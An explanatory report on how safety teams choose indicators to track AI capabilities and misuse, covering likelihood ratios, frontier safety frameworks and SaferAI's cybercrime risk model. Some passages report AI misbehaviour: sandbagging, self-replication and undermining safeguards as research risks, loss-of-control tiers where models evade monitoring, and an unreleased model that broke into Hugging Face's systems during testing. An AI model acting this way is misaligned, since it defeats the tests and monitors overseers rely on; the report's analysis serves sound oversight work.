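# Choosing indicators to monitor AI capabilities and misuse as systems and their use change

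## What is an indicator, and what can it tell a safety team?

AI monitoring means tracking what AI systems can do and what people do with them, so that somebody can act before serious harm happens. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) monitor their own products, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute do some monitoring from outside. Monitoring teams can't observe the danger directly, because nothing in a model's software records whether the model could help with a crime, and users who mean harm rarely say so. Teams therefore infer the danger from things they can measure, such as test scores, suspicious requests, reported incidents and the computing power used in training.

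Suppose a team at an AI developer wants to know whether its model could help a criminal break into a company's network. The team can't test this with a real criminal, but it has a test score showing that the model solved 60% of a set of hacking exercises. It also has a log of users' requests, some of which an automatic filter has flagged as suspicious. The *targets*, the things the team wants to know about, are how much help a criminal would get from the model and how many criminals are already getting it. The score and the flags are *indicators*, measurable things that the team watches because it believes they carry information about a target it cannot measure. An indicator is also called a *proxy*, which emphasizes that it stands in for the target. A proxy can rise or fall while the target stays the same.

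### From a worry to a number

Social scientists, who have spent decades measuring things like democracy and ideology that can't be measured directly, use "indicator" more strictly than people in AI safety do. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies their practice to AI and divides measurement into four levels. The first is a background concept, here "help with a break-in", which different people will understand differently. Researchers narrow this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition in observable terms that specifies which criminal, what sort of company and which steps of the attack. Indicators belong at this second level, as variables such as the number of attack steps the model completes without human help. The third level is the instruments, which are the exercises and marking rules that give the variables their values, and the fourth is the measurements.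 People in AI safety mostly use "indicator" for both the variable and the instrument.

Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to go straight from a background concept to a measurement instrument. A test then circulates under a name like "mathematical reasoning", and it is hard to say exactly what its score measures. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) addresses the same problem with concepts like "fairness" and "creativity", and explores using AI to help narrow them. In its two case studies, AI assistance made this work more feasible but had clear limits.

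A safety team that doesn't first define what it is measuring may end up watching the wrong thing. Carter Musheno writes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, that "an impressive skill is not automatically a dangerous capability." The relevant measure is how much the model adds to what a particular actor could already do, which the field calls *uplift*. Musheno cites two contrasting results from biology. In one, non-experts with a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed the multi-stage work. A team's estimate of uplift could therefore depend on whether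 it assessed written plans or laboratory work.

### Tests, thresholds and safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed survey of the evidence, uses *evaluation* for any systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or impacts, before or after release. A *benchmark* is a narrower kind of evaluation. It is a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks, usually with a numerical result, so that people can compare systems. The 60% in the example could come from Cybench, a benchmark of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

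A model's score on a benchmark can vary widely with the prompts, the software tools, the time allowed and the skill of the person using it, as CSIS warns. *Elicitation* means drawing out a model's best performance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the organisation SaferAI, calls for testers to match the effort that real attackers would put in, including giving the model extra computing time to work on its answers. If testers put in less effort, the score shows only the minimum the model can do. A high score is then still informative, but a low one may mostly reflect poor elicitation.

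An indicator affects what a team does only when a rule links it to an action. A *threshold* is a value of an indicator, or a described level of capability, at which a team has said in advance that it will act. Because safeguards take time to build, a team may also set a lower *alert threshold*, so that it can start building them before the dangerous level is reached.

Campos and colleagues distinguish two kinds of indicator. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable proxy for the level of a risk, such as performance on hacking tasks. A *key control indicator* is a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard works, such as the number of conversations per month in which users get round the model's refusals. The two are paired, so that if a risk indicator reaches its threshold, a control indicator must meet its own. In their fictional example, a developer whose model reaches 60% on Cybench must protect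 it against theft at "security level 3" to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage under 1%. That 1% limit is the *risk tolerance*, the amount of risk that the developer or society will accept, and it is separate from the two indicator thresholds. Any two of these three values determine the third. Campos and colleagues concede that such quantitative links are still hard to establish with present methods, so the 60% is not a measured danger point.

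The pairing helps even without good numbers, because it exposes promises that nobody can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety rules, criticizes one company for promising "rigorous security protocols" without defining "rigorous".

### Inputs, capabilities, and use and harm

Indicators fall into three families, according to where along the road from training to harm a team takes its reading.

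Inputs are the earliest indicators. The standard example is training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, which a developer knows in advance because it has to plan and pay for it. So far, more compute has been associated with more capable models. But the *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls compute an imperfect proxy. Better algorithms may let developers build a high-risk system with less compute, so a cut-off can miss small dangerous models and flag many large harmless ones for evaluation. The brief supports using compute at most as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

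Capability indicators are test results like the Cybench score. They measure what a safety team wants to know more directly than compute does, and the team can collect them before anyone outside has used the model. They don't show who will use the capability or for what.

Use and harm indicators, such as flagged requests, banned accounts and reported incidents, are collected after a system is released. Campos and colleagues expect them to correlate more directly with real harm, but they also depend heavily on who is counting and how. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes the number of accounts it bans. It reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (August 2025 update) and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). For the first half of 2026 it reported 11.4 million (July 2026 update), nearly eight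 times as many as in the previous six months.

The eightfold rise in bans over half a year may not mean that misuse grew eightfold. Anthropic gives no reason for the rise, and more users, more misuse, people opening accounts in bulk and better detection would all push the count up. Its stated grounds for a ban did widen, from breaches of the usage policy alone to include breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported countries, but the wider wording already applied to the earlier count of 1.45 million. The appeals add little evidence. Users filed 398,000 in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, roughly one for every ten appeals, but the appeals amount to under 4% of the bans, and people with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal.

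A *leading* indicator moves before its target does, and a *lagging* indicator moves after it. The label depends on the target. The hacking score leads actual break-ins but lags the capability, since a model must have the skill before a test can detect it. Planned training compute leads both. Bans and incident reports are the indicators closest to the harm, but they arrive last, sometimes long after the misuse. They are also incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remains limited for most risks.

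### How much is a sign worth?

Back to the log. The filter has flagged an account. How worried should the team be?

Doctors face this question with every test they order, and their standard tool is the *likelihood ratio*. As Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, define it, this is the probability of a given result in someone who has the disease, divided by the probability of the same result in someone who does not. For a safety team:

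likelihood ratio = P(sign, if the target is present) ÷ P(sign, if the target is absent)

A ratio of 1 means that the sign is worthless, because it turns up equally often either way. Parikh and colleagues treat anything above 10 as large and often conclusive, and anything between 1 and 2 as minimal. To use the ratio, one multiplies it by the odds that held before the sign appeared:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

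Suppose, then, that one account in 10,000 belongs to someone misusing the model. The filter catches 95% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Its likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.01 = 95, far above the doctors' line for a strong test. With a million accounts the picture is this:

| | Misused | Not misused | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
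| All | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,094 flagged accounts, 95, or about 0.9%, are misused. The odds that an account is misused are 1 to 9,999 before it is flagged and 95 to 9,999 afterwards. A flag therefore makes misuse about 94 times as probable, but the probability stays low because so few accounts are misused to begin with. People who hear that a filter catches 95% of misused accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others tend to guess a far higher figure, because they overlook how rare misuse is. Statisticians call this the *base-rate fallacy*.

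Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, about twenty of them traces of an intruder. Even a detector that never missed would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and he thought no one would bother to respond to them. The false-alarm rate limits such a system far more than the detection rate does. The same is true of the account filter. Raising its detection rate from 95% to 100% increases the share of correct flags only from 0.94% to 0.99%. To make half of the flags correct, the team would have to cut wrong flags from one harmless account in 100 to about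 one in 10,500.

Published test results often hide how strong the evidence from a flag is. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting disloyal employees from simulated company records, found two language models with the same F1 score of 0.80 on their verdicts. (F1 combines the share of real cases caught with the share of accusations that are right.) DeepSeek v3.2 had a baseline false-positive rate of 0.021 and escalated three people in all, while Llama 3.3 70B had a rate of 0.813 and escalated forty-one. Even if both caught every real insider, a flag from DeepSeek could have a likelihood ratio of at most about 48, and a flag from Llama at most about 1.2, which is almost no evidence.

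Test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases are misleading because harm seldom makes up half of real traffic. *SITO* (2026), a study of a commercial text-safety filter, therefore also estimates what share of flags would be correct if 1%, 5% or 10% of messages were harmful. It uses the pessimistic end of its error margins, because a filter with no false flags in the test would otherwise appear perfect at any level of harm. This caution is sensible because a filter that wrongly flags one harmless message in 100 still has about a one in twenty chance of getting through 300 harmless test messages without a mistake. Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 harmless messages with no mistakes.

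A weak-looking flag can still be useful. An account that the filter does not flag has only about one chance in 198,000 of being misused, so the team can focus on other accounts. Flags also become more informative when combined with other signs. If a second, independent sign with a ratio of 20 appears on a flagged account, the probability of misuse rises from 0.9% to 16%, and another such sign raises it to 79%. This calculation depends on the signs being independent. Two filters that react to the same words in the same message provide nearly the same evidence, so multiplying their ratios counts it twice.

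A likelihood ratio also depends on the conditions in which it was measured. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus* states the usual view that the ratio is largely independent of how common the disease is, which is why medical writers like it. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer’s disease* stresses that it can still change with the setting, earlier tests and the kind of patient. Similarly, a filter tuned on clumsy requests may do much worse against careful ones.

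The team's other indicator, the hacking score, is harder to treat this way. In principle, the team can ask the same question about how much more often a model would score 60% if it could help the criminal than if it could not. Reducing the score to "over the threshold" or "under it" loses information, since 61% and 95% then count the same, and Parikh and colleagues recommend separate ratios for separate bands of a result. Investigators can establish, with effort, which accounts in a sample were misused. But nobody has a comparable collection of models already known to be dangerous or safe in the relevant sense, so the ratio for capability scores is mostly expert judgement.

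Even with a well-measured ratio, a safety team can answer only one of three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the indicator *predicts* the target, so that knowing one improves a guess about the other. The second is whether it *measures* the target, so that a higher value means more of the target. The third is whether it *causes* the target, so that changing the indicator would change the amount of harm.

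## How do AI developers and regulators decide what to track?

Someone has to decide which harms need an indicator before a team can ask whether a given indicator predicts, measures or causes a harm. Testing is expensive, and no developer can test every new model for every conceivable misuse. The largest developers have published rules for making this choice, usually called *frontier safety frameworks*. Laws in California and the European Union now also give them legal reasons to do so.

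### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, spells out its rule. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company closely tracks a capability, as a "Tracked Category", if the risk it creates is:

- *plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm;
- *measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm";
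- *severe*: there is a credible threat model (a step-by-step account of how an actor could get from an AI system to the harm) that ends with thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- *net new*: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor, using the tools of about 2021;
- *instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

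Three areas meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area, *High* and *Critical*. A model reaches *High* when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches *Critical* when it creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well.

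All the criteria except "measurable" concern the harm rather than the indicator, but they still influence which indicators will be useful. If a harm is immediate or irreparable, counting incidents comes too late, so the team has to rely on capability tests before release. The drawback of these criteria is that they exclude slow harms that society could still correct, however large those harms might become.

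The "net new" criterion uses a fixed baseline of 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the one before, many small improvements could add up to a large one without any single model standing out. The company uses the same baseline for its High threshold in biology, which a model reaches if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known biological or chemical threat. Although the baseline is fixed, OpenAI may relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the other developer.

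For AI self-improvement, OpenAI names a leading and a lagging indicator of the Critical level. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation every four weeks, which implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024.

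The lagging indicator is easier to assess because it is partly a measure of elapsed time, although someone still has to judge what counts as a generation and how much of the speed-up the model caused. But it comes very late. At four weeks a generation, about three new generations of models would appear during three months of confirmation, which would have taken more than a year at the 2024 pace. The leading indicator could give warning before any of this happened, but OpenAI would first have to decide what makes a research scientist superhuman and how to test for it.

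### Risks that fail the "measurable" criterion

Unless each risk on the list must have a test, a company can claim to be watching a risk even though nothing it observes would oblige it to act. But how well a risk can be tested is weak evidence of how large it is, and requiring a test can keep a serious risk off the list because nobody has found a way to measure it.

OpenAI's answer is a second list, the Research Categories. It has five entries:

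- long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction;
- sandbagging, which means performing differently in tests from how the model performs in real conditions;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives, copies itself and gathers resources on its own;
- undermining safeguards;
- nuclear and radiological capabilities.

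OpenAI lists some of these categories because it thinks they need better threat models before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others, such as sandbagging, may cause no harm directly but could defeat the tests and safeguards that the Tracked Categories depend on. OpenAI commits to developing the threat models, working on the measurements, and reviewing each category periodically. It also lists possible responses. For instance, if a model may be sandbagging, testers should find a way to draw out its real ability or assume a cautious upper bound.

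OpenAI's Research Categories keep untested risks in view, but they have no High or Critical thresholds, so no test result in them automatically stops a release. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to this list partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. The physical barriers suggest the risk is lower, while classification only makes the risk harder to assess, yet OpenAI treats both as reasons for the move.

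OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework but dropped it in 2025, saying the risks did not fit its criteria. It stressed its definition of severe harm rather than any lack of tests, and said many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research organisation, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be moving away from treating persuasion as a core risk. OpenAI still investigated influence operations that used its products, so it kept indicators of misuse, but it no longer had a level of persuasive ability at which it had promised to act.

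Even the tracked risks are only partly measurable. A threshold such as "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" for every OpenAI researcher is a description, so OpenAI has to link it to test scores. For each automated test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that a model may have reached the described level. It can then order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

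Outsiders can check little of this from the framework alone. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework contains almost nothing about the evaluations themselves, which readers have to look for in the reports that OpenAI publishes with its models. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, some tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model. These positions are hard to reconcile, since a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out what the model can do.

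### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change its Preparedness Framework. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also had early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework so that it combined monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security across training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress.

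OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version of its Preparedness Framework by 1 December 2026, so version 2 seems to remain in force. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" for the safety documentation it thinks should precede large training runs. The company cited the Preparedness Framework when it designated Astra as its first model to be Critical in cybersecurity, although in 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

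OpenAI has already changed what it watches, however. In August it described monitoring what a model does during training and testing, whereas the Tracked Categories concern what a model can do. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model processes, and pass anything worrying to automated investigators that use more computing power. Those look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The aim is to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system picking up worrying activity, using roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models.

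Before the break-in, OpenAI monitored only some of its training, concentrating on the work it considered most dangerous. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any rule that uses estimated capability to decide what to monitor has this weakness, because a team that underestimates a model collects no evidence that could correct the estimate.

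OpenAI had warned of something similar in the 2025 framework. It said that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get around sandboxes (isolated test environments) and monitoring, and so damage the company's ability to track every other risk. OpenAI tracked hacking skills but kept long-range autonomy on the research list, without a threshold of its own.

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a much more general indicator. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers share a measure called *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. In a follow-up post on 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations to set common capability thresholds (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on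 superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). A developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

Perplexity is measurable, but it would not satisfy the 2025 criterion on its own because it doesn't track the potential for any particular harm. Pachocki acknowledges that it "does not directly correspond to a task we care about" in the list of weaknesses quoted in Mint's *Explained*. Thresholds of this kind, which are only a proposal for now, would limit the general pace of development, and developers would still need separate indicators for biology or hacking.

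### Other developers and the European Union

Google DeepMind decides what to track by working backwards from severe harm. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, identifies the main foreseeable paths to such harm and then defines "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum capabilities a model would need to take one of those paths. That version added harmful manipulation to the list of capabilities tracked, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own. Both laboratories could draw on much the same research, so the difference probably comes more from their rules and judgement than from the evidence.

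In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0, built around Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work. A written assessment can cover dangers that no test measures, but outsiders must then judge an argument, which is harder than checking whether a score has passed a threshold.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each of these, signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, with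 at least one tier above the level the model has reached.

Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with their assumptions. A company therefore has to describe the next level of danger before reaching it, and anyone who sees the estimate can later compare it with what happened.

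OpenAI has written two frameworks, and comparing them shows how much the rule for deciding what to track matters, even within one company. It uses the Preparedness Framework for its own policy and the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties in California and the EU.

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
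| Manipulation | Left out | Included, but with no tiers described |
| Nuclear and radiological | Research Category | Included with chemical and biological risks, but still under research |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked Category | Part of loss of control |
| Evading human control | Mostly in Research Categories | Tiers described, but "exploratory" |

The legal definition of severe harm starts at least twenty times lower in deaths and a hundred times lower in money than the Preparedness Framework's, yet OpenAI's capability thresholds have hardly changed. The second and third tiers for biology repeat the framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, and those for cybersecurity are very close. This suggests the thresholds are only loosely tied to any particular amount of harm. OpenAI seems able to use the same descriptions of worrying abilities with either definition.

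The European list includes manipulation again but doesn't provide a way to measure it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before it. This is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on accounts, audiences and money as well as on a model's skill. But monitoring after release relies on lagging indicators and is hard to reconcile with a requirement for measurable tiers.

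Loss of control is even harder to track. In OpenAI's second tier, a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. In the third, it is stealthy enough that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". A team can't rely on monitoring to detect when a model has reached a tier defined by the failure of monitoring, so it would have to infer this from other evidence, such as the model's ability to hide small faults in software when testers ask it to.

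### Warning signs and tripwires

Intelligence agencies have long had to watch for events they could not test. In *indications and warning*, analysts imagine a hostile act, such as an invasion, and list the steps an adversary would probably take beforehand, including moving troops, cancelling leave and clearing hospital beds. They then look for evidence of each step. Many of these signs have innocent explanations, so analysts look for several appearing together.

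The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applied this tradition to AI in February 2026 and proposed seven indicators of loss of control. The approach suits a risk with no good test, because a warning sign can be an event someone notices, not just a test score.

It also leaves much more to interpretation. Before the war of October 1973, Israeli intelligence saw Egyptian and Syrian forces gathering, but senior analysts took the Egyptian movements for an exercise because they did not believe Egypt was ready to attack. A threshold fixed in advance makes it harder to dismiss evidence in this way, because once the threshold is crossed the team has to explain why it isn't acting. A developer could combine the methods, using thresholds where it has tests and lists of warning signs for dangers that would otherwise remain in a research category.

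Company frameworks draw more on the idea of a *tripwire*, a capability that requires a developer to have certain protections in place once a model has it. Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes candidates and ties them to threat models, much as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. A developer with a tripwire commits to act on one well-defined capability, even if nobody has tried to misuse it, whereas a warning analyst adds up weak signs that something is under way.

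### What outside graders found

The most detailed outside assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%. Almost no company had set a quantitative risk tolerance. Without one, readers can see where a company set a threshold but not why. This is consistent with OpenAI keeping its thresholds despite a large change in its definition of severe harm. The researchers also found that companies generally did not specify the capability levels at which they would pause development.

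SaferAI's study uses the same approach to risk management as its own proposal for paired risk and control indicators, so a low mark partly shows how far a company is from SaferAI's model. The marks are also based on what companies have written down. A developer might test carefully but publish little, or publish an excellent framework and ignore it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, takes a broader approach in its *AI Safety Index*. For the edition based on evidence up to November 2025, independent experts graded eight companies' overall safety practices, and none got more than a C+. Because the overall grades also cover matters such as governance and information sharing, they are less useful for judging whether a given indicator is measurable.

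The SaferAI researchers also found that companies rarely search systematically for risks that nobody has yet identified. This gap directly affects the choice of indicators, because criteria like OpenAI's can sort only the dangers that somebody has already thought of. The 2023 beta of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* included a separate effort to look for "unknown unknowns". Such a search can't begin with a test, because nobody knows what to measure until the search finds something.

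## How does a team get from a feared harm to something it can measure?

Once a team has decided to track a harm, it has a threat model that describes the harm. It still has to work out which measurable things bear on which parts of that description. Two groups have published their attempts in enough detail to follow. SaferAI, which proposed the pairing of risk and control indicators, tried to use scores on hacking tests to estimate the damage in dollars from AI-assisted cybercrime. Researchers at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, proposed ways to track how far AI has taken over the work of building AI, which may or may not turn out to be harmful.

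### SaferAI's model of cybercrime

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object that frontier safety frameworks set thresholds for capability but never estimate risk. A developer following such a framework can't tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk, or whether the reduction is enough. In the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) give an example of the kind of claim they want instead: if a model scores above X on a test, one can be 90% confident that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion. Events can contradict such a claim. If a team predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses don't change, it knows it has made a mistake somewhere, whereas a prediction of "significantly" higher risk is compatible with almost any outcome.

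The method has six steps. The team chooses scenarios, breaks each one into factors, estimates the factors for a world without AI, chooses indicators, estimates how the factors change as the indicators rise, and combines the estimates into a range for yearly damage.

To choose scenarios, SaferAI combined types of attacker, target and method of attack. It then dropped combinations that were unrealistic, historically rare, close to another scenario or unlikely to benefit from AI. Nine remained, ranging from email fraud by an amateur, who diverts a company's invoice payments, to theft of missile designs by a leading state's top hacking unit. In the scenario SaferAI studied most closely, about ten experienced criminals with roughly $1 million break into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its website. They copy its data, encrypt its computers and demand a ransom of around $100,000.

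Every scenario has the same four factors:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, SaferAI broke the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as getting in, moving between machines and taking data out. The team kept only the tactics whose failure would end the attack. It estimated the chance that the attackers succeed at each one, given that they got past the previous one, and multiplied these chances together.

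The estimates for a world without AI come from government and police data, security companies, news reports and case studies. Much of this material is two or three years old, which suits the purpose because it describes a time before criminals used AI widely. The material is also sparse, because attackers seldom publish anything about failed attempts and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

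An invented example shows why the multiplication matters. Suppose that AI makes each factor moderately worse:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 20 | 26 | × 1.3 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 7% | × 1.4 |
| Damage per success | $400,000 | $440,000 | × 1.1 |
| Expected yearly harm | $40 million | $96 million | × 2.4 |

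No factor rises by more than 40%, but the harm more than doubles. The rise in the probability of success could come from even smaller changes. An attack with five steps, each with a 55% chance of success, works about 5% of the time. Raising the chance at each step to 59% makes the attack work about 7% of the time. A team that tests one skill at a time could see only small improvements and miss their combined effect.

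Errors multiply in the same way. Overestimating each of the four factors by 20% makes the total more than twice as high as it should be.

### From 24 benchmarks to two

SaferAI looked at 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and applied five criteria:

| Criterion | Why SaferAI wanted it |
|---|---|
| Unsaturated | The test must leave room for models better than the current ones |
| Credible | Other researchers accept it as a good test |
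| Relevant | Its tasks resemble the steps of a realistic attack |
| Statically scored | A given result always stands for the same ability, which rules out marking by a language model and rankings of models against each other |
| Rankable by difficulty | The hardest task a model can solve can stand for its overall ability |

Most of the 24 failed because they consisted of multiple-choice questions, which don't resemble an attack, or relied on a language model to mark the answers. The two that passed were Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) draws on 25 open-source systems whose maintainers run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. An AI agent has to detect, exploit or repair a flaw. SaferAI used the detection tasks, which it considered the hardest and most relevant.

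The team then matched each factor to one test. It generally used Cybench where an attacker needs cryptography or creative tool use, and BountyBench where the attacker has to exploit flaws in software that companies use.

Murray and colleagues say that both tests meet all the criteria, apart from relevance to some steps of an attack. This is generous for BountyBench, which had no usable difficulty ranking, so the researchers had to make one. They had a language model order the tasks in four different ways, merged the four lists and asked a human expert to check part of the result. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took over each exercise, and SaferAI used that time as a rough measure of difficulty.

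The ranking fitted the evidence badly. The best agent on record at the time, OpenAI's Codex running the o3 model, had detected five flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 on a list of 47 that ran from easiest to hardest. To convert this into a single level of ability, the team added up the five ranks, which gave 113, and then counted up from rank 1 for as long as the running total stayed at or below 113. Ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to detect the 14 easiest flaws. The agent had detected only two of those 14, and its other three successes were among the 20 flaws ranked hardest.

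Human solving times are an imperfect guide too. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) points out that Cybench's difficulty labels, which depend on those times, do not always reflect how AI models perform. A criterion like "rankable by difficulty" therefore needs to specify for whom the tasks are difficult, which SaferAI did not do in its screening.

### What the experts estimated

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked only on the ransomware scenario. For each factor, the experts read about a benchmark task and assumed that the criminals had an AI system that could solve that task and every easier one. They then gave a best guess for the factor and its lowest and highest plausible values, and said how confident they were that the true value lay in between. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert made 50 sets of estimates. The experts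 discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study.

One scenario took weeks or months of skilled people's time. For the other eight, SaferAI prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. A human expert checked all the resulting values for plausibility.

The researchers compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of the damage, were up to 70% lower, and the humans' figure for the total increase in risk could be more than ten times theirs. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said that it could solve all the easier ones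 too. The humans also made mistakes. One gave a value three times lower than the figure without AI, apparently having ignored that figure.

SaferAI combined the estimates using a Monte Carlo simulation. It drew a random value for each factor from one expert's ranges at a time, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times to get a spread of possible yearly damage. Expected damage was higher with the best AI systems of autumn 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was significantly higher still with AI able to solve the hardest tasks on both tests.

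"Seven out of nine" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because SaferAI had already removed scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference, and the count rests largely on simulated experts. The two exceptions, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, are also doubtful. The simulated experts argued that current AI might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but they also gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than SaferAI had used for a world without AI, which lowers the average by itself. For quantities, SaferAI used a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the most likely damage from an attack is $2 million and the range is $1 million to $15 million, the mean is $4 million. If the range is only $1 million to $3 million, the mean drops to $2 million, even though the most likely value is the same.

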